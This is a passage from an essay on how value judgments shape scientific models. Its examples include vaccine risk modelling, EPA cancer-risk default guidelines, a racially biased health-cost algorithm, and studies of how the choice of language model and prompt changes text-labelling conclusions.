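In *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, Harvard and Winsberg (2022) distinguish two risks that philosophers often treat as one. They reserve "inductive risk" for the risk of endorsing a false claim. *Representational risk* is the risk that the choice of what to include, or how to represent it, will not suit the purpose of the people who use the result. This can happen without any false statement.

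Their main example is a clinical trial in which a company compares its new drug with a placebo and correctly reports that the drug works better. This result is inadequate for a doctor who wants to know whether the new drug works better than the one patients already take, because the trial doesn't show that. A false number can also be adequate. For example, a climate model might vary the strength of gravity between the equator and the poles to make up for leaving out an effect of the Earth's rotation.

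One can object that this just redescribes the choice of research question, which Rudner set aside as too easy. A placebo-controlled trial answers a different question from the one the doctor asked. Harvard and Winsberg reply that choosing what to investigate also affects what people believe. In 1925, a decision to fund research on smoking and cancer would predictably have changed how likely scientists thought a link was, even though nobody could have known in which direction.

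The objection has some force if a report makes clear which question it answers. Adibi and colleagues acknowledged that risk within an age group depends on exposure, medical history, work and socioeconomic status, so they were open about the idealization. But their main conclusion extends to "a personal risk level for those over 40", and someone who read only that sentence could easily mistake an average for personal advice.

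Judging a model by its purpose also requires knowing the purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this test can work badly when the people who produce data are not the people who use it. A modeller who posts results online faces a similar difficulty, since a health minister, a bus driver and a journalist may read them for different reasons.

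### Whose values should guide the choices

Harvard and colleagues want members of the public to take part at every stage, from deciding whether a model is worth building to deciding how much evidence its conclusions need. Experts know more about viruses, but they are no better than anyone else at deciding which harms matter. Modellers should consult people with different values and social positions, beginning with those they have persistently excluded. Two or three people in similar circumstances would not be enough. The AstraZeneca model involved no formal collaboration of this kind, and people who joined early attempts elsewhere described "working in the dark" with researchers.

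Intemann (2015), in *Distinguishing between legitimate and illegitimate values in climate modeling*, would judge each choice by its purpose. On this *aims approach*, scientists may rely on social and ethical values as far as these promote scientific and social aims that the public has democratically endorsed. If the public wants climate policy to share costs fairly, a model that gives only total damage is inadequate, because it does not show who bears the damage. For vaccines, an aim of minimising deaths might justify a model without income, while an aim of reducing the gap between rich and poor would require including it. Scientists would have to judge which variables served the aim, without needing a public vote on each one.

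Parker and Lusk (2019), in *Incorporating user values into climate services*, look instead to the person who asked for the information. They argue that providers of climate services, which supply forecasts for particular decisions, should find out which errors their users most want to avoid. Lusk (2020), in *Political Legitimacy in the Democratic View*, gives the example of a manager who needs projections of the water level in Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River. If several rainfall projections are equally credible and running out of water would be a disaster, the provider can choose the one with the most frequent drought instead of averaging them.

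The vaccine model's users disagree about which error is worse. A provincial official may fear an outbreak, while a home worker may fear harm from a vaccine that was hardly needed. A single model built around the official's preference would guard against the wrong error for the worker. Access is also a problem. *From participatory to inclusive climate services for enhancing societal uptake* reports the common criticism that providers tailor climate services to users who are already able to adapt rather than to those who most need help, and it proposes citizens' assemblies as a remedy.

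Lusk recognises that a user's values may differ from the public's. If a representative body has already decided that research should prepare for the worst case, the provider should follow that decision whatever the client wants. But when people are still debating priorities, each group can bring an analysis that reflects its own concerns. One group might use the driest projection to argue for a deeper water intake, while another might use an average to argue for more efficient farming. Lusk requires that everyone be able to see which values shaped each analysis. This seems a better use of user preferences than a single tailored answer, although it favours groups that can afford an analysis.

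### Cost, delay, conflict and wanted results

The AstraZeneca doses were ready when Adibi and colleagues published their estimates. If the province had waited several weeks for a public panel, people might have died in the meantime. Intemann answers that timely results are also in the public's interest, and that democratic support comes in degrees. A quick consultation with a varied group would be better than none. Officials could also consult people between emergencies about recurring questions, such as whether to report results by income.

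Consultation may not produce agreement, because people who see vaccination as a duty could want different variables in the model from people who see it as a personal choice. A majority vote would leave the minority without the information it wanted. When the dispute is about what to report, publishing both versions gives each group its information, but the province still has to adopt one policy. Lee (2021), in *On Non-epistemic Values in Climate Science for Decision Support*, proposes that climate scientists openly adopt some values, such as human security, as part of their field. A shared commitment to security would rule out some choices, but both sides of the vaccine dispute could appeal to it.

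A more serious worry is that people will use value judgments to get the answer they want. An official who wanted high uptake could ask modellers to leave out exposure at work, and every remaining figure might still be accurate. Under Intemann's approach, scientists may not pursue aims that lack democratic support, such as stalling regulation, or discard alarming data about a coast that will become uninhabitable. Harvard and Winsberg consider a different safeguard, in which values may directly determine what a model represents but may not count as evidence that a claim is true. This would stop an official from declaring the vaccine safe because that would be convenient, but the official could still choose groupings that make it look safe. People should therefore settle the groupings in advance, as with the measure of waiting times.

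### What people could have settled beforehand

A panel could have discussed some of the choices before any programming began, such as whether to compare more than two policies, whether side effects and costs mattered, and whether people needed separate results for home workers or crowded households. It could also have asked for a reproduction number suited to each region.

Other choices depended on what the modellers found. They had to look for data before they knew whether a breakdown by race was feasible, and they took death rates for people under 50 from one agency and for older people from another. A panel would be unlikely to have thought to ask about that split, but it could have left a general instruction, such as to run every official estimate and report where the answer changes, much as written rules do in cancer risk assessment. The modellers could choose the wording "far outweigh"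 only once they had results to describe. Adibi and colleagues also added new strategies to the list of policies, and further tests of their assumptions, in a revision.

Winsberg (2025), in *Managing Values in Science*, doubts that people can ever specify their values in advance for scientists to apply. If he is right, a health ministry could not give an AI system a statement of its values and leave it to build the model. The ministry could choose the outcomes and groupings first, but the system would have to stop and ask the ministry when, for example, the data on race turned out to be poor.

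Deadlines make such pauses harder. Harvard and Winsberg quote an interview with a health economist who recalled inventing a model's assumptions with a colleague "literally in a week" and still seeing other people use them. An AI system that borrowed those assumptions from a published model would repeat a choice that two people made in a hurry and for a different purpose.

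## Cancer risk assessment: modelling choices fixed by written rules

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses hundreds of chemicals, and many of the same open questions come up each time. Unlike the British Columbia modellers, who had only weeks to decide what belonged in a model of one vaccine, EPA can answer a question once, in writing, and apply the answer to chemicals nobody has tested yet. It adopted its first formal guidelines for assessing cancer risk in 1976, and people still argue about what such guidelines should contain and how strictly to follow them.

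The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) did much to shape the present system. Critics had challenged the government's decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, and Congress wanted to make the science behind such decisions more reliable and objective. The Council, which advises the US government on science, gave the task to a committee of scientists, lawyers and others from universities, industry and a trade union.

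### Where the science left a choice

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. An assessor asks whether a chemical can cause cancer, how the risk changes with the dose, and how much of the chemical people take in, then combines the answers into an estimate of the harm. At many points the evidence is insufficient and the assessor has to make an assumption to continue. The committee called these points *components* and the scientifically plausible assumptions *inference options*. A component with two or more inference options is an unforced choice.

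The committee counted 25 components in the first step and 13 in the second. One component is whether a single positive animal study is enough or a second should confirm it. Another is whether benign and malignant tumours should count equally. A rule to count them equally would have settled part of the dispute over the dioxin slides, because pathologists who disagreed only about which tumours were malignant would have reached the same total. Pathologists could still have disagreed about whether a growth was a tumour at all.

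Some of these choices greatly change the answer. An earlier Council report used three mathematical models to estimate what dose of the chemical dimethylnitrosamine would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. A regulator who relied on the last model would allow 90 times as much of the chemical as one who relied on the first. The choice of method for converting animal doses to human ones can also change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35.

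Assessors cannot always tell beforehand which option is cautious. Suppose dosed rats have slightly more tumours than undosed rats in the liver, lungs and kidneys, but none of the three differences is statistically significant. Adding all the tumours together may then reveal a hazard. If only liver tumours have increased, adding the others may hide that increase. Assessors instructed always to take the cautious option would therefore not know what to do until they had the data.

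The National Academies committee described a scientist's choice of which animal data to use as "a mixture of fact, experience (often called intuition), and personal values", which are hard to separate, but it did not accuse assessors of distorting results. The scientist may regard the choice as expert judgment, while a government official sees a decision about how cautious to be.

### Choosing once for many chemicals

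The committee's remedy was the *inference guideline*, a written statement of which option assessors should choose. The chapter *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment* calls the prescribed option a *default* if assessors must use it unless the data support another. Without guidelines, an assessor who wanted to see one chemical banned and another spared could make cautious assumptions about the first and lenient ones about the second. Even if assessors always made the same choices, outsiders could not know what those choices were without them being written down.

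Guidelines were also meant to keep assessment distinct from *risk management*, which is deciding what to do about a risk in light of costs and politics as well as health. Two agencies could use the same risk estimate for a chemical and regulate it differently. But the committee did not recommend moving assessors into a separate organisation. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that separation reduced the influence of policy on assessments, and assessors need to talk to policymakers to know which options to evaluate.

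In its *Recommendations*, the committee proposed that experts and officials share the work of writing the guidelines. A board of experts would describe the options for each component, reject those that science could not support, and recommend one where scientists generally agreed. Officials would make the remaining choices after hearing from the public. The committee split over whether the board should also state a preference when scientists disagreed. Some members objected that the experts would then be recommending policy based on their own subjective judgments.

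Guidelines also differ in how hard it is to depart from them. In 1979, a group of federal agencies agreed to treat benign tumours as evidence that a chemical causes cancer unless "definitive evidence" showed that the chemical could not cause malignant ones. They did not define this evidence, but in 1980 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, did. Anyone who wanted an exception had to produce at least two good studies in each of two mammal species, all lasting the animals' full lifetimes. A qualified pathologist had to examine every slide personally, and OSHA had to have access to them.

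OSHA wanted to stop repeating the same arguments over every chemical and to keep its approach steady when policymakers changed. A strict test achieves both aims, but it can also exclude good evidence that takes another form. By 1983 OSHA had not based any published assessment on its rule, although a Supreme Court decision about benzene had meanwhile forced it to reconsider the policy.

The committee preferred flexible guidelines, under which assessors would use the default unless specific scientific evidence suggested otherwise. A panel of independent scientists would check whether each departure was justified. An agency would have to follow the guidelines until it formally revised them, but a company or a member of the public could still argue that a default was wrong.

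### What a straight line adds to the data

The best-known default concerns doses too low to test. A study of 200 rats can't detect a risk of 1 in 100,000, so toxicologists give the animals much larger doses and use a model to estimate the risk at lower doses.

Suppose 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day) adds 10 per cent to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. On a straight line from that point to zero,

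added risk = 0.10 × (dose / 10).

At 0.001 mg/kg/day the added risk is 0.10 × 0.0001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. If a million people receive that dose, the line predicts ten extra cancers, while a model with a threshold at 1 mg/kg/day predicts none. Both models fit the observation at 10 mg/kg/day, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

If the 10 per cent figure comes from rats, the assessor also has to convert the dose. The assessor could assume that the same number of milligrams per kilogram has the same effect in both species. For swallowed chemicals, EPA by default instead scales the total daily dose with body weight raised to the power of 3/4. A person of 64 kilograms weighs 256 times as much as a rat of 0.25 kilograms, and 256^(3/4) = 64. The rat's total of 2.5 milligrams a day, or 10 mg/kg/day, therefore corresponds to 160 milligrams a day for the person, or 2.5 mg/kg/day. Because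 the 10 per cent risk now occurs at a quarter of the dose per kilogram, every risk on the straight line is four times as high as it would be if equal doses per kilogram had equal effects.

| Model for low doses | Conversion from rats to people | Added risk at 0.001 mg/kg/day | Extra cancers among a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Same dose per kilogram | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Straight line | Body weight to the power of 3/4 | 4 in 100,000 | 40 |
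| Threshold at 1 mg/kg/day in rats | Either | None | 0 |

An official who receives only the number 40 can't tell that two assumptions produced it.

### The 2005 guidelines and the reason for caution

EPA responded to the committee in 1986 with guidelines that it intended to revise as science advanced. In the current version for cancer, *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), EPA tells assessors to fit a model to the observed data, choose a point near the lowest observed doses, and extrapolate from there to lower doses. How they extrapolate depends on the *mode of action*, the series of steps by which the chemical leads to cancer.

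Assessors use a straight line when the evidence indicates that risk is proportional to dose at low levels, or when they don't know enough about the mode of action to tell. They can take another approach if they have good evidence for it, such as evidence that a chemical causes tumours only at doses that injure tissue and force it to regrow, so that smaller doses would be harmless.

Using a straight line when the mode of action is unknown is deliberately cautious. EPA's *Summary Response to Public Comments* describes the policy as using "health-protective defaults when data are absent", which fits the agency's legal mission to protect human health. The reasoning is the same as Rudner's. Regulators who think that wrongly declaring a dose safe is worse than wrongly restricting it should demand stronger evidence for a threshold. EPA gives no ratio between the two errors, but defaulting to the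 straight line has a similar effect because anyone who believes in a threshold has to supply the evidence.

One objection is that the effects of cautious assumptions multiply. If four defaults each double the estimated risk, the final estimate is 2⁴ = 16 times as high, although nobody may have intended that much caution. People who commented on EPA's draft raised this concern and asked how much each default contributed to the final number. Under the guidelines, major assessments should include central estimates where practicable, which partly addresses the concern. An official who sees both a central and a cautious estimate can decide how much caution to apply.

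Some gaps in the guidelines do not favour caution. Animal tests usually begin when the animals are several weeks old and many of their organs have matured. Younger animals are usually more sensitive to carcinogens, so the tests can understate the risk. For chemicals that cause cancer by mutating genes, EPA assumes greater sensitivity early in life and adjusts the estimate upwards unless it has specific data. For chemicals that cause cancer in other ways but are also modelled with a straight line relating dose to risk, assessors use the same line for all ages unless they have data showing a difference between ages.

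The guidelines are vaguer about exceptions than the 1983 committee wanted. When EPA published them, it explained that assessors start with the data and use defaults only if uncertainty remains. If the evidence supports another model as well as the default, they report both. But EPA considered it "neither possible nor desirable" to write step-by-step criteria for using a default, and it relies on outside experts to review the judgment. The guidelines don't legally bind EPA either. Yet in 1994, another National Academies committee had warned that departures from defaults could become ad hoc without principles to guide them.

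### Chloroform: when the evidence contradicts the default

Chloroform is a by-product of disinfecting drinking water. US law requires EPA to set a goal for such a contaminant at a level with no known or expected harm to health, plus a margin of safety. For a substance that causes cancer and has no safe dose, the goal is zero. According to Casebriefs, the enforceable limit must be as close to the goal as feasible.

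In March 1998 EPA concluded that chloroform poses no risk of cancer below a certain threshold. A panel of scientists that EPA had convened supported this view, and according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the agency appeared to accept a goal of 300 parts per billion. But that December it kept the goal at zero, partly because, according to the opinion on vLex, it needed to consult its Science Advisory Board, whose report would arrive only after the legal deadline for the rule.

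The chemical industry sued. In March 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA had broken the Safe Drinking Water Act's requirement to use the best available evidence, and struck down the zero goal. EPA then removed the goal from its regulations. The court did not replace the zero goal with 300, so the agency still had to choose a number.

EPA's caution is harder to defend for chloroform than for most chemicals, because a needlessly strict goal could harm people as well as cost money. Chlorine kills germs and stops them growing in the pipes, so a utility that disinfected its water less to avoid a harmless trace of chloroform could make people ill. EPA could have argued that a mistake about the threshold would also harm people, but it had already stated that the threshold exists, so it could hardly rely on a default meant for missing evidence.

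The case also shows the value of an outsider who can enforce an exception. EPA's scientists and advisers had found the default wrong for chloroform, but it remained until a court applied the law. However, courts are slow and seldom expert in toxicology, and a family that thought a default too lenient might not have been able to afford lawyers, as the Chlorine Chemistry Council could.

### Defaults that nobody wrote down

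In 2009 the Council returned to the subject in *Science and Decisions*. By then some major assessments were taking more than ten years. EPA had been working on trichloroethylene, a chemical linked to cancer, since the 1980s and did not expect to finish before 2010. A loose test for exceptions can add to such delays, because anyone who dislikes a result can propose another model and ask for time to study it.

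The committee proposed a clearer test, described in an overview published by Macmillan. EPA should replace a default only when an alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. If an alternative is about as plausible as the default, EPA should keep the default but also report the alternative's estimate. This seems a good compromise, because readers still learn how much the alternative would change the answer. "Clearly" leaves room for judgment, though, and people who fear different errors may disagree about whether an alternative passes.

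The committee also pointed out assumptions that assessors were making without any written rule, such as that an untested chemical carries no risk. Suppose a factory replaces a solvent that has an estimated cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 with one that nobody has tested. The estimated cancer risk falls to zero, although the new solvent may be more dangerous. The cautious defaults for tested chemicals make the untested one look even better.

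Another unwritten assumption was that everyone of the same age is equally susceptible to carcinogens. The resulting average can hide a much higher risk for some people, as with the age groups in the AstraZeneca model.

Assessors left these choices unstated, even though their field had spent decades listing its choices. The 1983 committee had considered differences between groups, asking how to estimate exposure for those at special risk and how to combine groups with different sensitivities. But until an agency writes down an answer, assessors may keep treating everyone of the same age alike without noticing the assumption.

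### The guidelines in 2026

In April 2026, EPA's website still listed the 2005 guidelines as its guidance for assessing carcinogens. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Why the EPA mismeasures cancer risk of chemicals*, an opinion piece critical of the straight-line default, argues that pressure from industry and environmental groups has kept EPA from changing a model it knows to be flawed. When EPA's science advisers discussed an update in 2019, opponents of the change suspected the government of trying to weaken regulation. The default therefore provides stability, but partly because the two sides have been unable to agree on a replacement.

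The standing of the assessments, and who would carry them out, changed in 2026. Since 1985 a separate EPA programme, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), had assessed more than 500 chemicals, and regulators across the country relied on its results. On 27 April the agency's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told staff to review decisions based on those results. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026) reports that his memo cited complaints that the programme's caution had "inflated" concerns about risk.

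According to Salon's *A huge setback* (2026), the memo ends the programme and gives its work to the offices that write regulations. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, told Salon that polluters could now use the memo to dispute almost any rule based on an IRIS number. EPA replied that nobody may ignore existing regulations and that changing them requires public participation.

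The 1983 committee's findings do not settle this dispute. It saw no clear evidence that a separate organisation protects assessments from policy, so the move alone does not show that assessments will get worse. The committee also wanted officials to decide how cautious to be, but by revising the guidelines in public, for all chemicals at once. If EPA finds its estimates too cautious, it can propose a different default and invite objections. If it instead reviews the estimates office by office and leaves the guidelines unchanged, it is harder to see whether EPA is equally cautious about every chemical.

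Formaldehyde has already prompted a dispute of this kind. The California Attorney General and other states object that EPA's new draft calculation excludes exposures too low to cause sensory irritation, even though such exposures might cause illness over many years. Excluding them has much the same effect on the estimate as setting a threshold at the level where irritation begins.

People outside EPA are starting to make some of these choices. *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that EPA's latest data on toxic air pollutants lacked estimates of cancer risk for the first time in nearly 25 years. Anyone who wants an estimate now has to choose how to calculate it. California has drafted its own cancer value for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. *Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program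 demise* (Borst, 2026) reports that the draft value is very close to the one EPA adopted in 2016. If EPA changes its value, the country could have two official estimates of the same gas's cancer risk, which uniform guidelines were supposed to prevent.

### Preregistration: a rule for a single study

Scientists in many fields use a smaller version of the same idea, called *preregistration*, in which they file a dated analysis plan before they see their results. If they then try several analyses and present the most striking one as if they had always intended it, a reader can catch them by comparing the plan with the paper.

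A plan prevents this only as far as it is specific. Suppose researchers plan to test whether a supplement improves sleep, "adjusting for age and excluding outliers". They could measure sleep in hours or by how rested people feel, enter age as a number or in bands, and define an outlier in either of two common ways. The plan therefore allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. In practice the analyses share data, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5 per cent. A plan that specified hours of sleep, age in years and one definition of an outlier would allow only one analysis.

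Even that plan can fail if, say, a third of the devices that record sleep unexpectedly stop working. The researchers could have written beforehand that they would switch to questionnaires if more than 20 per cent of the recordings were missing. If they didn't, they can report both the planned and revised analyses, much as EPA's assessors report a default model and an alternative together.

Researchers usually write their own preregistration plans, whereas EPA's guidelines apply to assessors who may not have chosen them. Preregistration therefore guards against choosing a measure because of its result, but not against choosing a poor measure at the start. If the British Columbia modellers had preregistered a comparison that left out non-fatal side effects, the omission would have been public and dated, but women who cared about those effects would still have had no answer. Those women could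 have objected earlier if somebody had shown them the plan.

### Giving an AI system the same rules

A regulator could give an AI system the cancer guidelines and ask it to assess a chemical. Where the guidelines prescribe a single option, the system would have little to decide, like an AI analyst given a complete specification. But a rule can fix a choice only if someone has foreseen that choice. To allow for new evidence, the rule also needs a test for exceptions and someone to apply it.

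Leaving the last task to the AI system would restore much of the discretion that the rules had removed. The guidelines call for a straight line when information about the mode of action is insufficient, so the system would have to decide how much evidence is enough, which is the question Rudner raised. A system that accepted thresholds on moderate evidence would approve higher doses than a stricter one, and either result could be defended under the guidelines.

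The regulator could instead have the system calculate the risk with and without the proposed exception, and ask a panel to choose. In the earlier example, the panel would see estimates of 40 extra cancers with the default and none with the threshold, along with the evidence for each. Its members would need enough expertise to judge that evidence, and they could not spend weeks on every chemical. If the system flagged the exceptions that change the result substantially, they could concentrate on those.

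The 1983 committee also asked that written assessments state which options the assessor used and explain any departure from the guidelines. An AI system could do this in a table that lists, for each of the 38 components in the first two steps, the option chosen and its effect on the estimate. The table would omit any choice that nobody anticipated. To look for such choices, the regulator could give the same data and completed table to a second AI system. If the second estimate differs and neither system has made an error, the table has left out a choice that affects the estimate.

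## Health need and text labels: what a measured category stands for

Nobody can observe "health need" directly, the way a pathologist can see tumours on a slide, so anyone who wants to measure it has to choose a proxy. The makers of one widely used American algorithm chose spending.

Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such product, which scored patients by predicting what their health care would cost. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, the software is used for 70 million patients a year.

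### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who received extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this share to 46.5 per cent.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But patients with the same spending were not necessarily equally sick. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care is unequal, white people are more likely than equally sick people from racial minorities to seek treatment, and so to have higher medical bills.

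Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of treatment a year for patients who can easily see a doctor, and $1,500 for patients who can't. The programme admits anyone with predicted spending of at least $8,000. A patient with good access is admitted with four conditions, since 4 × $2,000 = $8,000. A patient with poor access and five conditions is not admitted, because their predicted spending is 5 × $1,500 = $7,500. Both predictions may be exactly right, and a better forecasting method would only predict the same $7,500 with more certainty.

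Changing the target does help. If the programme ranks patients by their number of conditions, the patient with five comes ahead of the patient with four. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting a more direct measure of need improves both accuracy and fairness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they later developed a corrected algorithm, and also that their findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. (The 46.5 per cent is the share with no disparity at all, not a result that the corrected algorithm achieved.)

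Choosing a new target also requires judgment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares total costs with two alternatives, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. A simple count of conditions gives mild asthma the same weight as kidney failure, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people with poor access to care. Using avoidable costs favours patients whom better care could keep out of hospital, and they are not always the sickest. Whether programme places should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most is a value question. Total spending is harder to defend than either alternative. It suits an insurer forecasting its bills, but comparing it with illness shows that it is a poor stand-in.

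People chose to use cost as a measure of need, and the algorithm applied that choice. Anyone who read the design could have questioned it, but a doctor who saw only the score was less likely to. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that some doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment instead of good health.

### Value judgments inside a definition

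"Patients with high scores have the greatest health need" is a *mixed claim*. Alexandrova proposed this term in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* for an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. Harvard and colleagues applied the term to the "benefits" of the AstraZeneca vaccine.

Her main example is well-being. Psychologists measure it as a balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as good functioning, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. One study she cites found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth makes people better off therefore depends on the measure. This differs from Rudner's problem of how much evidence to require, because a researcher who knew everyone's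 emotions and life satisfaction exactly would still have to decide which of them was well-being.

Alexandrova warns that researchers may impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may not notice that they have made a value judgment. She mentions a British Treasury economist who insisted, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

Alexandrova accepts mixed claims, but she wants researchers to state the value judgments in their measures and check whether a finding holds under other definitions. If it doesn't, they should let the people concerned help choose the definition. Between 2010 and 2012, for example, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public what a measure of national well-being should include. The resulting measure combined people's reports of happiness and life satisfaction with facts such as life expectancy. For other measures,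 Alexandrova proposes moderated discussions between researchers, officials and a representative sample of the people the measure will affect. She admits that these would be expensive and might not work. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a post about her book on the subject, she adds that the field's legitimacy depends on choosing a definition openly and with the relevant people, not on finding the "right" one.

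### Whether stipulating a definition is enough

The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested a simpler approach in 1961, which amounts to stating the definition as a condition. A researcher can test the claim "if well-being means life satisfaction, a higher income increases it" without believing that well-being is life satisfaction.

Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose the definition, and researchers keep facing value decisions as they work. Psychologists who define well-being as authentic happiness, for instance, must also decide what makes happiness authentic. Her main objection is that scientists learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists believe attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know how growing up in institutions harms orphans. A rule that scientists handle only facts would waste this knowledge.

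*Values in science* (Peters 2020) defends Nagel. Researchers could adopt the definition that most people in a community accept, or report how many people accept each definition. Whoever chooses the definition can still use the scientists' knowledge by consulting them. The "if" also guards against both of the dangers Alexandrova describes, because it keeps the definition explicit without recommending it.

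Stipulating a definition protects the truth of a finding but not the people affected by how somebody uses it, as the health algorithm shows. The statement "If need means future spending, these are the neediest patients" was roughly true, and printing it beside every score might have alerted doctors. But the hospital had a limited number of places, and by filling them from the scores it acted as though need did mean future spending. The careful wording would not have helped a sick patient who was left out. Peters accepts a similar point, that scientists who studied well-being only under some obscure definition could be perfectly objective and still deserve moral criticism.

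Peters does not answer the point about recurring decisions. A stipulated definition avoids them only if it is complete enough to settle every case, and such a definition is hard to write when the cases are thousands of speeches or social media posts.

### How a change of prompt can reverse a finding

Social scientists often turn texts into data by labelling them, for instance to find out which party gives more populist speeches. They usually write a *codebook*, which defines each category and explains how to label difficult texts. Research assistants used to do most of the labelling, but many researchers now use language models.

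Suppose a researcher has 100 speeches from each of two parties. In Party A, 20 speeches both praise ordinary people and attack the elite, 30 only praise ordinary people, and 10 only attack the elite. In Party B, the numbers are 15, 5 and 30. Which party looks more populist depends on how the researcher defines populism. Party A does if a speech must have both features (20 speeches to 15), but Party B does if attacking the elite is the only requirement (45 to 30).

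| What counts as populist | Party A | Party B | More populist party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising ordinary people and attacking the elite | 20 | 15 | A |
| Any attack on the elite | 30 | 45 | B |
| Any praise of ordinary people | 50 | 20 | A |
| Either one | 60 | 50 | A |

If the prompt only asks whether each speech is populist, the language model has to define what counts as populist. One model may apply the word mainly to attacks on the establishment and rate Party B as more populist, while another may require both elements and give the opposite result. A small change to the prompt, such as adding "anti-establishment" as an explanation, could also reverse the result. In the hospital, people chose what would stand for need, whereas here the model determines what stands for populism, and the researcher may not know that there was a choice.

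Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, on subjects such as hate speech and the ideology of British party manifestos. Eighteen models, with at least five prompts for each task, produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economic policy than Labour ones. They ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on the models' labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

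About 31 per cent of the conclusions drawn from the best models' labels were wrong, compared with about 50 per cent for the smallest models. Random conclusions would have been wrong about 62 per cent of the time. The most common error was missing a difference that appeared in the human labels. But in 4 to 16 per cent of the cases with a real difference, depending on the model, the models' labels showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

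A dishonest researcher could do much worse by picking a convenient model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues could this way produce a significant difference for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where none existed, hide 98.1 per cent of the real differences and reverse 68.3 per cent. Even with only the seven best models, they could invent or hide a difference in nearly 70 per cent of cases. This manipulation happens before the researcher makes any choice about the statistical analysis.

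The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be lower today. The study also concerns a narrower problem than the one in the table. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed and counted mistakes against the remaining human labels, which they treated as correct. In the populism example, a label can't be counted as a mistake until somebody decides what "populist" means.

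### Whether models follow a written codebook

A codebook could let people set the boundary of a text category beforehand, as EPA's guidelines do for chemicals. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes it as the primary means of controlling the quality of labels when language models do the labelling. But the models have to follow the codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, found little evidence on whether they do, though more has appeared since.

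Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions in three political codebooks, so that the definition of a rally, for example, might appear under the name "march". A model that followed the codebook would then label rallies as marches. On news reports of protests, their main model, the small Mistral-7B, used the new definitions 11 per cent of the time and the original meanings 56 per cent of the time. On party manifestos, the figures were 3 and 30 per cent. Further training on human-labelled texts made the models more accurate under the original codebook, but also more likely to use the original meanings when the definitions were swapped.

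The test is artificial, since no researcher would call a rally a march, and it covers only models whose weights anyone can download. It also swaps whole definitions between names and does not test smaller changes, such as a stricter definition of populism. Still, a researcher whose definition departs from ordinary usage has reason to check that the model is using it. Mishra and colleagues found a partial remedy in adding example texts with matching labels to the prompt, after which the models followed the swapped definitions much more often.

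*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook that makes fine distinctions between events. If a prisoner announces a hunger strike, the label is "threaten". If the prisoner goes through with it, the label is "protest", and if the prisoner ends it after negotiations, the label is "yield". Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average score of four small models from 0.457 to 0.633, where 1 is perfect. Yet in a test on 312 examples, reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2 per cent of the labels. The order of the entries has nothing to do with what a protest is, so nobody could defend these changes as a different interpretation of the definition.

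Newer models do better. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three doctoral students the same codebooks for tasks from 14 published studies. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, the students' agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. The models also disagreed with each other most about the texts that divided the students, which suggests that many disagreements came from unclear texts or rules.

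When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several of the models came close to that. This shows that the new rules were clearer, but not that they drew the boundary in the right place. For example, a rule that counts any attack on the elite as populist is about as clear as one that counts any praise of ordinary people. Labellers could agree almost perfectly under either rule, but they would name different parties as the more populist depending on which rule they used.

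### Telling a mistake from a disagreement

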